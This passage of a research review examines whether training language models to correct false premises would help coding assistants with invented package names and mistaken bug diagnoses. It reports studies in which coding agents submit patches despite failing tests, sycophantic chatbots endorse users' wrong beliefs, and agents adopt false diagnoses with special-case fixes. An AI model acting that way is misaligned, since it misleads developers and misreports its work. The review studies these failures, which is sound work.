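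The arithmetic assumes that training does not change $N$, which may be wrong. Training a model to challenge false names in requests might also make it more careful with names in general, so that it invents fewer of its own or falls back on the few packages it knows best. In the 2024 study, models that recommended a smaller variety of packages also tended to invent fewer. But general ability also affects the natural rate. Krishna and colleagues found a correlation of -0.79 between a model's hallucination rate and its score on HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems. A fall in natural hallucination after premise-correction training would therefore be evidence of transfer only if the same model improved less after equally long training on something else.

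### When an invented name returns in the user's next message

The division between induced and natural hallucination becomes less clear as a conversation goes on. Suppose a developer asks how to read a settings file, and the model's code imports `pyyamlplus`. The developer runs the code, gets a `ModuleNotFoundError`, and asks how to install `pyyamlplus`. The first question contained nothing false, but the second assumes that the package exists, a false premise that came from the model. Premise-correction training applies directly to the second question. The model should reply that it made a mistake, that it knows of no such package, and that PyYAML can read the file.

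Spracklen and colleagues designed their measurements with this kind of developer in mind. They gave the model its own code and asked which packages it needs, as a developer might after seeing the error and coming back for help. The question's premise, that each import in the code corresponds to a package, is false if the model invented one. Their published rates therefore include some of these mixed cases, but they do not show how often a model repeated the invented name or dropped it.

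In a test for transfer, the two methods could lead to different conclusions about whether the training had reduced natural hallucination. A model that learned to object to its earlier inventions would leave them out of the list of packages. Its rate would then fall by the method of Spracklen and colleagues, even if its first replies were no better than before. The rate would stay the same by Churilov's method, which looks only at first replies.

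Models often have the knowledge to catch such names. Spracklen and colleagues took real and invented package names from the models' output and asked four models whether each was a valid Python package. GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek correctly judged names from their own output more than 75% of the time. CodeLlama did worse because it called most names valid. GPT-4 Turbo judged names from other models about equally well, which is encouraging for developers who check one assistant's package names with another.

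The models had thus written names that they could often recognize as wrong, a lapse like GPT-3's about tigers' eggs. But asking only whether a package is valid makes the task easy, because the question contains no false premise and invites doubt. A developer who asks how to install `pyyamlplus` assumes that it exists and doesn't invite doubt. Chen and colleagues saw many corrections disappear when they put a false claim inside a task, so accuracy in the mixed case is probably lower. The model's earlier use of the name may lower it further, since the model would have to contradict itself to correct the user.

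Prompting models to check the names they generate has also helped less than these scores suggest. Spracklen and colleagues asked models whether the packages they had just listed were valid, then had them answer again without the ones they rejected, up to five times. DeepSeek's rate of invented packages fell from 16.14% to 13.04%, and CodeLlama's from 26.28% to 25.51%. Zheng and colleagues lowered the rates of three open models by two to three percentage points with a similar procedure in Rust. One likely reason for the small gains is that a model asked to replace an invented package can invent another.

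Even a model that always corrected itself in its next reply would give limited protection, because the developer has to write back first. If the original reply included a command to install an invented package, the developer will probably run it. The command fails if nobody has registered the name, and the developer may then ask about it, but if an attacker has registered it, the command succeeds and the developer has no reason to ask. Later correction therefore works best against broken code and often comes too late against malware.

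When a coding agent runs code containing a name it invented, the error message repeats that name. The agent's next step rests on the same false assumption as the developer's question, but no user has stated it. The usual premise-correction training puts the false premise in a person's question, so it gives the model no practice with this situation.

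## Wrong claims about a program and mistaken bug diagnoses

A model can often test a claim about why a program fails by reading or running the code, as with the `average` function, but it needs a registry to check whether `pyyamlplus` exists. Mistaken diagnoses are still harder to answer well. The developer is usually right that something is broken, so the model has to accept the symptom, reject the explanation and then find the real cause. Many diagnoses are also correct or partly correct. Developers often know things about a program that the code doesn't show, so a model that distrusted every diagnosis would lose useful information.

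### A bug, a wrong cause and a revealing test

An online shop lists ten products to a page and uses this function to work out how many pages a category needs:

```
def pages_needed(items, per_page):
    return items // per_page + 1
```

The `//` operator divides and drops the remainder, so `25 // 10` is 2. A developer notices that a category with 20 products has three pages, the last of them empty. She tells the assistant that the function always counts one page too many and asks it to remove the `+ 1`. The diagnosis is plausible, since the answer is 3 instead of 2 and there is a `+ 1` in plain view. An assistant that accepts it changes the last line:

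```
    return items // per_page
```

The developer reloads the category, sees two pages and closes the bug report. But a category with 25 products now also has two pages, and its last five products no longer appear in the shop.

One more run of the original function would have exposed the mistake. If it always counted one page too many, it would do so for 25 products. They need three pages, and `pages_needed(25, 10)` returns 3, so the diagnosis is false. The `+ 1` is right whenever some products are left over and wrong only when the products fill their pages exactly. The function should therefore round up:

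```
    return (items + per_page - 1) // per_page
```

| Products | Pages needed | Original function | Without the `+ 1` | Rounding up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 20 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 25 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

*Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (Huang, Mustafin and colleagues, 2025), a study of programmers debugging with and without language models, distinguishes valid fixes from correct ones. A fix is valid if the program compiles and the observed failures go away, and correct if it removes the underlying fault. Deleting the `+ 1` is a valid fix, because the empty third page goes away, but not a correct one. As an extreme example, the paper describes a patch that returns the expected answer in the reported cases and changes nothing else, which here would be `if items == 20: return 2`.

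They also point out that the tests for a fix should differ from the ones that revealed the bug. A developer with a mistaken diagnosis is likely to break this rule, because the case that suggested the diagnosis is the obvious one to try again. Both fixes give the same result for 20 products, and only the other rows show that one of them is wrong. The most helpful reply would therefore include the corrected line and the result for 25 products.

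### Misleading comments and hints

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Refining Critical Thinking in LLM Code Generation*, measured how often models notice faults in the material supplied with a coding problem. Their benchmark, FPBench, contains 1,800 problems, made by altering each of 600 short Python exercises from HumanEval and MBPP+ in three ways. They tested 15 models released between 2023 and 2025, including GPT-4, o4-mini and Qwen3.

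Two of the three alterations delete information. One removes a variable name, a constant, an operator or a comment at random. The other removes the second most important piece of information, ranked by how much the solution depends on it. Neither adds anything false to the problem, so the results resemble those for incomplete requests, such as the prism task with the word "triangular" removed. Only the problems with misleading comments and hints test how models respond to false claims, but the overall FPBench scores average all three kinds.

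GPT-4o wrote these comments and hints, and the researchers filtered them by hand. They placed the comments next to important parts of the code, such as loops, conditions and return statements. A typical comment above an endless loop states that it runs at most three times. Others claim that a function ignores its inputs or that a condition is never true. The hints are more technical. One gives the running time of binary search as linear in the length of the list, when it is logarithmic. A careful reader could refute most of these comments and hints from the code alone.

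Each problem came in one version that contained only the false statement and another that also told the model to check the premises for errors. The results therefore give rates of both unprompted and prompted detection. These are the figures for seven of the models on misleading comments and hints:

| Model | Unprompted detection | Prompted detection |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 42% | 55% |
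| GPT-4.1 | 29% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 25% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 25% | 37% |
| o4-mini | 16% | 75% |
| o3-mini | 14% | 70% |

The 15 models found an average of 28% of the errors without being told to look (range 14% to 59%) and 61% when told to (range 37% to 86%). DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini both found 70% when told to look, but DeepSeek-R1 found 59% without the instruction and o3-mini only 14%. The two models seem about equally able to spot a false comment and differ mainly in whether they mention it unasked. Chen and colleagues found a similar lapse when they put false claims inside work tasks.

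The prompted rate gives a rough idea of how much a model could gain from training that only taught it to point out errors it can already find. The potential gain is 56 percentage points for o3-mini but 16 for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, because Qwen missed most of the errors even when told to look for them. Qwen would also have to get better at reading code, which training on false-premise questions, such as those about the sun's eyes, would probably not teach.

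These estimates are probably too generous. Telling a model to look for errors implies that there are some, and a model that reported an error every time would score 100%. FPBench includes the original version of each problem, without the error. Li and colleagues could have used these to measure how often the instruction leads models to object to true statements, but they used them only to compare answer lengths.

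The unprompted rates may also be too low because of the prompts' instructions. The prompts for this part of the test ask the model to predict a function's input or output, not to write or repair code. All five forbid any extra information, and two tell the model to ignore the comments, so a model that followed them would not mention a false comment. A developer who asks for a repair would normally want to know about it.

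DeepSeek-R1's lead may also be partly due to how much of its reasoning was visible. Its answers to the sound problems averaged 1,756 tokens (word fragments), whereas o3-mini's averaged 363. If the longer answers include its reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 may have been credited for doubts that a user would never have seen. The paper is also not fully consistent, so small differences between models deserve little weight. Its text gives DeepSeek-R1's overall unprompted rate as 0.43 in one place and 0.57 in another, and its table gives 0.57.

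FPBench counts an error as caught only if the model reports it. Li and colleagues chose not to run the code against tests, arguing that a program can pass its tests and still go against what the user wanted. This is reasonable, but it means the scores don't show how much harm the false statements did. A model that silently disregarded a wrong comment and predicted the right output would be scored as missing the error, just like a model that believed the comment.

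Instead of training the model, a developer could include an instruction to check premises in every request, but that makes answers longer. Across all three kinds of problem, GPT-4.1's average answer grew from 295 tokens on the original problems to 554 on the faulty ones with the instruction, and GPT-4.1-mini's grew from 247 to 601.

### Wrong diagnoses in real bug reports

The comments in FPBench are generic remarks attached to short exercises, whereas in a real bug report a person explains in good faith what they think went wrong. SWE-bench, a widely used test of coding agents, consists of such reports from open-source Python projects. The agent receives the report and the whole project and must write a patch that passes the project's tests. In *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) noticed that the reports often include the user's theory of the cause, that some of these theories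 are wrong, and that agents frequently follow them.

One report concerned `f1_score`, a scikit-learn function that grades a model's predictions. Its `labels` setting restricts the average to certain categories. The reporter wrote that the function averages over all categories whenever the chosen ones include number 0. According to Zhang and colleagues, the real cause was that the function ignored the setting. The agent accepted the reporter's explanation and added a branch beginning `if 0 in labels:`, which left the first category out of the average. With three categories, a user who asked for numbers 0 and 1 would then presumably get the average of 1 and 2. Like `if items == 20`, the branch covers only the case in which somebody noticed the bug.

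To produce more cases like this, the researchers chose SWE-bench problems that at least three of five models had already solved, so that a failure would more likely come from the misleading text than from the difficulty of the bug. They gave o4-mini the bug report and the correct patch and asked for two or three sentences that blamed something else. The false diagnosis had to sound professional, stay close to the code that the real patch changes, and propose no change. They added it to the report and had an agent running on GPT-4.1 work on the problem until it had gathered its information and was about to act. Each model in the test then received the record of the agent's work up to that point and wrote only the next step.

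o4-mini also judged these steps, with the real patch in view, and sorted them into three groups. In the best group, the model tested the diagnosis or found the cause on its own. One problem in the astronomy library Astropy came with a diagnosis that placed the bug in the code that sets an attribute called `mask`. The agent read that code and saw that it only stores the value it receives. If the diagnosis were right, the code would change the value, so the agent went to look at the code that creates the object.

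In the middle group, the false diagnosis seemed to influence the model without fully convincing it. An agent working on Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, searched for the function the diagnosis had blamed but did not repeat the claim. A careful programmer would also open that function to test the claim, so this group may include some agents that were starting to check the diagnosis properly.

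In the worst group, the model adopted the diagnosis and acted on it. Zhang and colleagues give an example from the web framework Django, which was mishandling memoryviews, a Python type for raw bytes. The agent added lines to the function `make_bytes` to convert them, although it had seen that another function, `force_bytes`, already could. The researchers call the patch redundant and incorrect, but that is doubtful. The agent had also seen that `make_bytes` does not use `force_bytes` for memoryviews and turns any unfamiliar type into text, which would garble the data. Django now converts memoryviews in `make_bytes` too. So some of the steps the judge counted as misled may have been sound.

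Models fell into the worst group in 20% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) to 49% (Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model) of cases, with GPT-4o at 35%. This range excludes DeepSeek-reasoner, which could not complete the test because some records were too long for it. The figures cover the broader category of ill-specified instructions, which includes website tasks from the WebArena benchmark, so the rate for bug diagnoses alone may be different.

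The rates are also less exact than they look. On a sample of 160 cases from all categories of the benchmark, the judge agreed with human annotators about 76% of the time. It also counted an empty reply as misled. Each model wrote only one step, so the rates do not measure how many wrong patches would have followed. A model whose first step was wrong might have corrected itself when a test failed.

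*MIRAGE-Bench* and FPBench measure different parts of a good reply. A model can do well in *MIRAGE-Bench* by repairing the real fault without telling the developer that her diagnosis was wrong, but in FPBench it scores only if it mentions the error. The shop's developer would be better off with a silent correct fix than with a warning and no fix, but without the warning she might remove a `+ 1` from the next function she sees. Premise-correction training directly rewards mentioning the error. It would improve the fix only if the model, after noticing the false diagnosis, also looked for the true one.

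### Running the code is not always enough

Coding agents can catch a wrong diagnosis by running the program they changed, but they sometimes ignore the results. Another category of *MIRAGE-Bench* covers this failure. Zhang and colleagues collected records in which an agent using GPT-4o had tested its patch, received output showing that the bug remained, and submitted the patch anyway. They cut each record off just after the test output and asked other models for the next step.

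In one of the original records, a scikit-learn function returned rows of zeros instead of probabilities. After the agent patched it, the agent's test script still printed some rows of zeros. The agent saw nonzero numbers in other rows, concluded that every row was fixed, deleted the script and submitted its work. In another record, the agent's own edit caused the test to crash with an index error, but the agent decided that the crash was a separate problem.

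Given such output, the models treated the bug as solved or stopped useful work in 19% to 40% of cases, again excluding DeepSeek-reasoner. These rates may include some web tasks. They cover only moments where GPT-4o had gone wrong, so they don't represent ordinary sessions. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer agents may read their test results more carefully.

An agent can read a test's output correctly and still miss a mistake if it ran the wrong test. In the shop example, an agent that removed the `+ 1` and ran `pages_needed(20, 10)` would see the right answer, 2, and have no reason to doubt the fix. The developer's report suggests that test, and her false diagnosis makes it look sufficient. To find the mistake, the agent must work out what else would be true if she were right, and test a case she did not mention.

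### What agreement costs the developer

A wrong diagnosis can do further damage if the developer keeps believing it. Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, studied this with 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning. Each student had to improve two programs that train a model to sort people or wines into two classes. The researchers had planted four errors in each program. One model, for instance, was overfitting, which means it memorized its training examples instead of learning a general pattern. Students who thought it was learning too little would be inclined to make it more complex, which usually makes overfitting worse.

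The students worked on one program with an agreeable chatbot and on the other with a less agreeable one, for 10 to 15 minutes each. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1. A separate model that had seen the solutions read the students' messages and gave the chatbot a list of their misconceptions. Only the agreeable chatbot had instructions to go along with the user, and the other tended to correct the mistakes on its list.

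The researchers scored each repaired program by F1, a common measure of how well a model picks out the class of interest. They then expressed a student's result as a share of the possible improvement,

$$\frac{F1_{\text{student}} - F1_{\text{start}}}{F1_{\text{best}} - F1_{\text{start}}},$$

so that 0% means no better than the faulty program and 100% means as good as the researchers' own repair. Students achieved 49.3% on average with the less agreeable chatbot and 4.8% with the agreeable one. Individual results varied widely, but the difference was statistically significant, and the improvement with the agreeable chatbot was not distinguishable from zero.

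The students put misconceptions into their questions about equally often with both chatbots and relied on them to a similar degree. The difference came from the advice they got. One student asked the agreeable chatbot a question based on a misconception, got code unrelated to the real problem, and spent several more messages trying to make it run. The less agreeable chatbot made students less confident in their wrong beliefs, as measured by a quiz before and after each session, while the agreeable one had no significant effect. The number of quiz statements that students judged correctly did not differ significantly.

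This is good evidence that correcting a mistaken diagnosis helps when the assistant has been told about the mistake. It is much weaker evidence about ordinary assistants, which would have to find the mistake themselves. The agreeable chatbot was also more extreme than most, since the researchers had told it to agree. The 44-point gap therefore probably overstates what a developer would gain from switching to a model trained to correct false premises. The study was also small, and the researchers encouraged students to write down their theories first, which may have given the chatbots more misconceptions to respond to than usual.

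Seventeen of the 24 students (71%) did not notice the difference in agreeableness, and some who had seen a difference attributed it to how they had worded their questions. The students rated the two chatbots about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable, but felt that their programs had improved more with the less agreeable one. This is a problem for training on users' approval, because if developers can't tell that an assistant has endorsed a wrong diagnosis, their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings will do little to discourage it.

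Corrections also do not always persuade users. One student believed that a model could not be overfitting because it used only six features (the inputs it bases predictions on). The less agreeable chatbot said this was wrong, but the student ignored the advice and later rated the chatbot low on reliability. The program printed scores for both the training data and the test data, and a much better score on the training data is the usual sign of overfitting. Comparing the two scores in the reply might have been more convincing than simply contradicting the student, just as showing the result for 25 products would be in the shop example.

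### Treating a diagnosis as a hypothesis

In *LLM-as-an-Investigator*, Marozzo and Liò (2026) propose that an assistant treat a user's explanation as one possible cause to investigate, not as evidence for that cause. In the shop developer's report, the empty third page is an observation, and the claim that the function always counts one page too many is a possible cause. An assistant can therefore accept what she saw without accepting her explanation.

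Their system keeps a list of possible causes and gives each a weight. When the user answers a question, the system estimates how well the answer fits each cause and updates the weights:

$$w_i^{\text{new}} = \frac{w_i\,\phi_i}{\sum_j w_j\,\phi_j}.$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of cause $i$, and $\phi_i$ is larger the better the answer fits that cause. Suppose the assistant starts with a weight of 0.8 on the developer's explanation and 0.2 on the true one, which is that the `+ 1` is wrong only when the products fill their pages exactly. It then learns that the function is right for 25 products, which fits the true explanation well ($\phi = 1$) and the developer's badly ($\phi = 0.1$). The weight on the developer's explanation falls to $0.08/0.28$, or about 0.29, and the weight on the true one rises to about 0.71. The weights are rough guides and don't decide the final diagnosis by themselves.

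The more important part of the method is how it chooses questions. Before the system analyses each answer from its first interview with the user, one component looks for a finding that would count against the leading explanation. If the system's two lines of reasoning later agree on a cause, it still looks for a rival that no question has seriously tested. Marozzo and Liò use the example of a water pump that sometimes fails to start. If the pump delivers water normally once it is running, a permanent blockage is a less likely cause. In the shop example, the same approach would lead from 20 products to 25.

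Marozzo and Liò built their test cases from 303 forum threads about mechanical, electrical and hydraulic faults, and included paired tests in which the user suggests a plausible but wrong cause. None of the threads is about software, so even a strong result would be only indirect evidence for coding assistants. The setting is also harder in one respect, because the system may ask only what the user already knows. It limits how far a single answer can shift the weights on possible causes, which makes sense when answers come from memory. A coding agent can run a new test in seconds, and a result that contradicts the diagnosis can rule it out altogether.

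An agent could therefore handle a mistaken diagnosis more reliably than a nonexistent package, even without special knowledge of the project, but it needs the habit of trying to refute the diagnosis before acting on it. Questions with false premises, such as those about tigers' eggs, may encourage a model to express doubt, but they give it no practice in choosing a test, because it can answer them from memory.

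## What general premise-correction training teaches and how far it could carry over

A model may fail to correct a false premise because it lacks the relevant fact, or because it has the fact but doesn't use it. Researchers first designed premise-correction training for the second case. The training worked on ordinary questions, though it had drawbacks. Whether it would work on coding requests depends on several things that nobody has tested together.

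### FalseQA and its side effects

In 2023, Hu and colleagues took several already trained models and trained them further (fine-tuned them) on FalseQA, their dataset of 2,365 pairs of questions. The models are now so old that their scores are outdated, but the experiment still shows clearly what the training changes.

The annotators had to write questions with obvious mistakes. The most common kind, at 23.2%, gives something a property it lacks ("How long has the Sun been transparent?"). Two less common kinds are more like a request for a nonexistent package. Of the questions, 11.3% involve something that cannot exist, such as human wings, and 4.6% ask for an item beyond the end of a list, such as the 50th largest province in China.

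Hu and colleagues trained models on 1,187 pairs and tested them on 687 others. The models learned to begin each reply with a label, "tricky question" or "true question", and then explain the mistake or answer the question. The best was MACAW-11B, a question-answering model with 11 billion parameters. It objected to 8.7% of the false premises before training and 88.8% afterwards. Training on only 256 pairs raised the rate to 81.3%.

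The training also damaged the model's answers to ordinary questions. To measure this, the researchers used ARC-DA, a set of school science questions, and scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how far its words overlapped with reference answers:

| MACAW-11B | False premises caught | Ordinary questions labelled tricky | Quality of ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.7% | 0.0% | 55.0 |
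| After FalseQA | 88.8% | 12.6% | 32.3 |
| After FalseQA with replay | 85.6% | 1.4% | 49.1 |

Needless objections explain only a small part of the lost quality. Even if the model had scored zero on every question it wrongly labelled tricky, the average would have fallen by about 7 points, but it fell by 23. The rest probably came from forgetting, as a model trained hard on one narrow task tends to get worse at others. Replay, the remedy in the last row, mixes ordinary questions into the training, and it removed most of the damage with little loss of the new skill.

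The 1.4% figure makes the retrained model look safer than it was, because it comes from school science questions, which look nothing like trick questions. The edited true-premise twins in FalseQA, such as the question about Bill Gates's software, are a harder test. The published accuracy implies that the model, even with replay, labelled about 12% of them tricky. In code, the equivalent is a request that names a real package with an unlikely name.

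The test questions came from the same twenty annotators and the same categories as the training questions, so the scores show only that the model could handle new questions of a familiar kind, not that the skill transfers. They do include one discouraging hint about packages. The models easily spotted mistakes of logic and causality, but generally struggled with questions about items beyond the end of a list. To object to a question about the 50th Chinese province, a model has to know roughly how many provinces there are, and PyPI is a far longer list. The hint is weak, though, because the test had only about thirty such questions.

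### Questions people really asked

The false premises in people's real questions are less obvious than the one in "How many eyes does the sun have?" For *CREPE*, Yu, Min and colleagues (2022) collected about 8,400 questions from a section of Reddit where people ask for simple explanations. Annotators checked whether the top-voted comment on each question exposed a false premise, and found one in about a quarter of the questions. One person asked what uses the 70 gigabytes that seem to be missing from a one-terabyte disk. No space is missing, because the disk's advertised size and the size the computer reports are in different units.

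The share of questions with false premises depends on what counts as false. According to Yu and colleagues, another group using the same forum found 10% because it left out questions whose premise was only partly wrong. Neither figure measures how often developers ask for packages that don't exist, since people who post on a forum for explanations have already noticed that something puzzles them.

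Models in 2022 were moderately good at identifying what a question assumed but bad at judging whether the assumption was true. Yu and colleagues attributed much of the difficulty to retrieval, because the models searched a large body of text for evidence and often failed to find the right passage. A few months later, Hu and colleagues concluded nearly the opposite, that the models already had the knowledge and only needed to activate it.

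Both can be right because they chose their questions differently. Hu and colleagues asked for mistakes that any reader would spot, so the fact that refutes each one almost certainly appeared many times in the model's training data. The person with the one-terabyte disk made a mistake that many readers would also make, and a developer who asks for `pyyamlplus` is much more like that person.

The kinds of mistake in the training data also matter. In a sample of 50 false premises from *CREPE*, 22% were wrong claims about how facts are connected, often about cause and effect, and 6% (three questions) assumed that something existed when it didn't. A model trained on such questions would get a fair amount of practice with wrong claims about causes, which might help with mistaken diagnoses, but almost none with things that don't exist.

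### Training by reward

Hu and colleagues suggested reinforcement learning as the next step, and some later work has pursued it. Shapira and colleagues proposed a penalty for agreement in 2026, but it is still theoretical. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* reports a full training run of its method, ACA-RL, but that method deals with questions that lack a premise, not ones that contain a false premise.

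The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on worked examples, then trained them and Llama-3.1-8B by reinforcement learning. This kind of training normally includes a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point, but the researchers set it to zero so that the models could try a wider range of replies. That makes a real change of behaviour easier, but it probably also makes the kind of damage FalseQA caused more likely. As with replay, the training mixed in answerable questions.

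All the training questions came from DeepscaleR, a collection of mathematics problems, and the researchers removed a premise from some of them. A reader can discover that a maths problem lacks a number by trying to solve it, but working on the request for `pyyamlplus` won't reveal that the package doesn't exist.

### What transfer to code would require

The case for expecting transfer rests on four claims:

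1. The training teaches a general habit of checking what a request assumes, not just a knack for recognizing trick questions.
2. A coding request sets off the habit, even though it is an order and nearly all the training examples were questions.
3. The model can tell that the assumption is false, for instance that a package does not exist.
4. The mistake begins in the user's request.

If all of these claims hold for some kind of coding request, a trained model should correct false premises in that kind of request more often. If any one fails, the training will do little for those requests. A short literature search found no experiment that tests the claims together, although one may exist, so the evidence for each is indirect.

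### A general habit of checking

BullshitBench, a test by Peter Gostev, comes closest to measuring a general habit of correcting false premises. The current version, described on the website of the model-ranking organisation Arena, has 100 nonsensical questions, 40 about software and the rest about finance, law, medicine and physics. The questions use real technical terms and sound legitimate. One legal question, for example, depends on the "Fiduciary Intensity" of the paragraphs in a board resolution, which nobody measures. Three models grade each reply as clear pushback, partial pushback or acceptance of the nonsense.

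The share of replies with clear pushback ranged from 2% for GPT-4o-mini to 91% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Qwen 3.5 scored 78%, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro each scored 48%, and DeepSeek V3.2 scored 13%. These models have since had successors. The published account also isn't fully consistent, because it lists Claude models in all of the top eleven places, with scores down to 74%, yet Qwen's 78% would rank among them.

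Scores for each field would show whether the habit extends to software. The only statement about them comes from a DEV Community post by Drew, which reports that models catch software nonsense more reliably than medical or physics nonsense. The post gives no figures, and Drew drafted it with an AI tool. The leading model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, failed to push back clearly on about nine of 100 questions. Even if all of those were about software, it would still have pushed back on about 31 of the 40 software questions, so whatever made it object worked in more than one field.

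The grades may not be reliable. Arena reports that the judges agree about 80% of the time. *BullshitBench v2*, Ashita Orbis' re-analysis of 8,000 of the graded replies, published on a personal website, found that at least one judge dissented on 30% of them. It also calculated a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.664, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. That is just under the 0.667 that researchers conventionally require for even tentative conclusions. One judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, hardly ever used the middle grade.

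The grading rules also don't separate noticing a mistake from refusing to go along with it. When Gemini 2.0 Flash got the question about board resolutions, it replied that "Fiduciary Intensity" is not a standard legal term, then offered a definition and built a scoring system on it. All three judges gave it zero. By Ashita Orbis's count, about 6% of the replies with the lowest grade contain an explicit statement that something is wrong with the question. A zero is reasonable from the point of view of someone about to run an install command, because a warning followed by the command leaves them no better off. But it is misleading as evidence of what the model noticed.

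Arena infers from the gaps between companies that models can be trained to detect nonsense. That may well be true, but the gaps don't show it, and they show even less about which training would work, because companies differ in their data, model size and fine-tuning all at once. Anthropic publishes documents that commit it to making Claude correct mistaken users, which might explain Claude's lead. Reply length might also explain it. Claude's replies in this test were roughly a third as long as those of other models, and the judges had to consider whether the answer outweighs the pushback, which favours short replies.

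Models that learned partly from Claude's output offer a rough check on whether the habit of correcting false premises carries over. According to Ashita Orbis, six entries from companies that Anthropic has accused of training on millions of Claude's exchanges averaged 0.646 on the two-point scale, compared with 0.656 for models with no known Claude data and 1.352 for Claude itself. So copying Claude's answers did not pass on the habit. It may be hard to pass on, or the copied exchanges may have seldom contained a false premise, leaving few corrections to copy.

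Comparisons within one company are somewhat better. Arena reports 43% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 91% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, while OpenAI's models went from 12% with GPT-4o to 48% with GPT-5.4. But a company also changes many things between model generations, so these gains don't isolate the effect of premise-correction training.

If detecting false premises is a general habit of a model, its detection rate should be similar across subjects. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 1,200 flawed mathematics problems. One of the simplest flaws is an added statement that contradicts an earlier one, so that a library's German books make up both 10% and 20% of its stock. Some of the same models were also tested on FPBench, the coding test with misleading comments, and three of them detected mistakes unprompted at almost the same rate in both tests. o3-mini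 detected 14% in each, GPT-4.1 detected 28% in maths and 29% in code, and DeepSeek-V3 detected 41% and 42%.

The agreement between the maths and code tests is encouraging for transfer, because it suggests that each model has a fairly fixed tendency to point out false premises. But the rate rose from 4% in maths to 16% in code for o4-mini and from 20% to 59% for DeepSeek-R1, so the tendency is not fixed for every model. The two tests also have very similar designs, which may explain part of the agreement. Even if a model has the same tendency in both subjects before training, training it on only one may not necessarily raise the tendency in the other.

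Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) report a contrary result in *The Confidence Manifold*. They trained probes on 11 models using TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions. A probe is a simple classifier, trained here to predict whether an answer is correct from the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it reads text. On new TruthfulQA questions, the probes had an AUC between 0.80 and 0.97. AUC is the chance that a probe ranks a random correct answer above a random incorrect one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

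The probes did much worse on other material. Applied unchanged to questions about science, common sense and fact-checking, eight models' probes averaged between 0.39 and 0.66. On a fifth dataset, HaluEval, they scored 0.18 to 0.47, which is worse than guessing, but a probe trained on HaluEval reached 0.99. The models represented correctness in each dataset, but along different directions in their activations, and the directions for TruthfulQA and HaluEval were almost at right angles.

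If premise-correction training works by teaching a model to act on one such signal, training on examples about suns and tigers might not teach it to act on the signal that matters in code. Cho and colleagues found that more varied training data could help. When they trained probes on three datasets together and tested them on a fourth, unseen dataset, the average score rose from 0.39 to 0.81 with Mistral-7B and from 0.66 to 0.91 with Qwen2-7B. The three GPT-2 models, which are much smaller and not instruction-tuned, gained almost nothing.

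These experiments measure internal signals, not how a model behaves after training. The models read answers that the researchers supplied instead of writing their own, and none of the datasets contains code. Fine-tuning also adjusts the whole model, so it might use several signals at once, while a probe uses only one. The study gives reason to doubt that training on a single style of false question would generalize, and to mix styles and subjects, but it doesn't show how much fine-tuning would help on code.

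### Orders instead of questions

Most of the 2,365 false premises in FalseQA are phrased as questions. The group closest to coding requests, 12.3% of the total, asks for a list of items and includes some instructions, such as "List three vegetables that tigers feed on." The phrasing matters because Chen and colleagues found that models correct far fewer false claims when they appear inside a task than when they are stated alone.

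The usual structure of a reply may be part of the reason. Yu and colleagues found that about two thirds of the corrections in their sample of Reddit comments used a recognizable word or phrase, most often a negation, and 80% of these came in the first sentence. A model trained on such comments learns to open with the correction. When asked for code, though, a model often opens with the code, which starts with imports. Before it writes any prose, it has already written `import pyyamlplus` and several lines that depend on it, and a correction would have to contradict them. This mechanism is a guess, but it would be easy to test by training a model on replies that state any problem before the first line of code.

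Developers can't rely on later checks to make up for a model's failure to object to a false premise. *Verification Trap* (2026) compares coding problems with and without false premises on three benchmarks. Every model solved a smaller share of problems at the first attempt when they contained false premises, and this held on every benchmark. A common remedy is to have a model write many programs, test them and keep the best, but false premises still lowered the success rate with 64 candidates.

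This is partly because the models wrote substantially fewer tests that could expose a wrong program when given a false premise. Irrelevant extra text reduced such tests less, so the longer prompt alone does not explain the drop. In the shop example, a model that believes the function always counts one page too many will tend to test it on 20 products, where the developer's claim holds. The habit of checking helps only if the model applies it before writing either the code or the tests.

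### Willingness and knowledge

Whether a model corrects a false premise depends on two things that are easy to confuse. Let $k$ be the chance that it can tell the premise is false, and $w$ the chance that it objects when it can tell. Ignoring lucky guesses, the share of false premises it corrects is

$$C = k\,w.$$

Premise-correction training of the FalseQA kind mainly raises $w$, so it can't lift $C$ above $k$. Li and colleagues tested models on flawed maths problems with and without an instruction to look for errors, which allows a rough estimate of $k$ and $w$. On average, the 15 models flagged about 26% of the flaws without the instruction and 66% with it. If the rate with the instruction stands for $k$, then o4-mini, which went from 4.0% to 74.2%, had a $w$ of about 5% and could gain 70 points from training that made it flag the errors it can find. DeepSeek-V3, which went from 40.5%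 to 68.8%, could gain 28 points.

As with FPBench, the rate with an instruction overestimates $k$. Hu and colleagues also saw an extreme case of needless objection. With no examples in the prompt, one version of GPT-3 labelled 98.5% of the false-premise questions tricky, but it was right on only 53.2% of all questions, so it must also have labelled about 92% of the sound ones tricky. With two pairs of examples in the prompt, its accuracy rose to 75.2%.

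Finding out what a model knows is difficult. Hu and colleagues took their pilot test as evidence that the models had the relevant knowledge, but in the published replies, MACAW-11B answered yes when asked directly whether tigers lay eggs. After training on FalseQA, it answered that they don't. The training may have made a fact the model already knew easier to retrieve, or it may have made the model more inclined to answer no. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say what the models knew.

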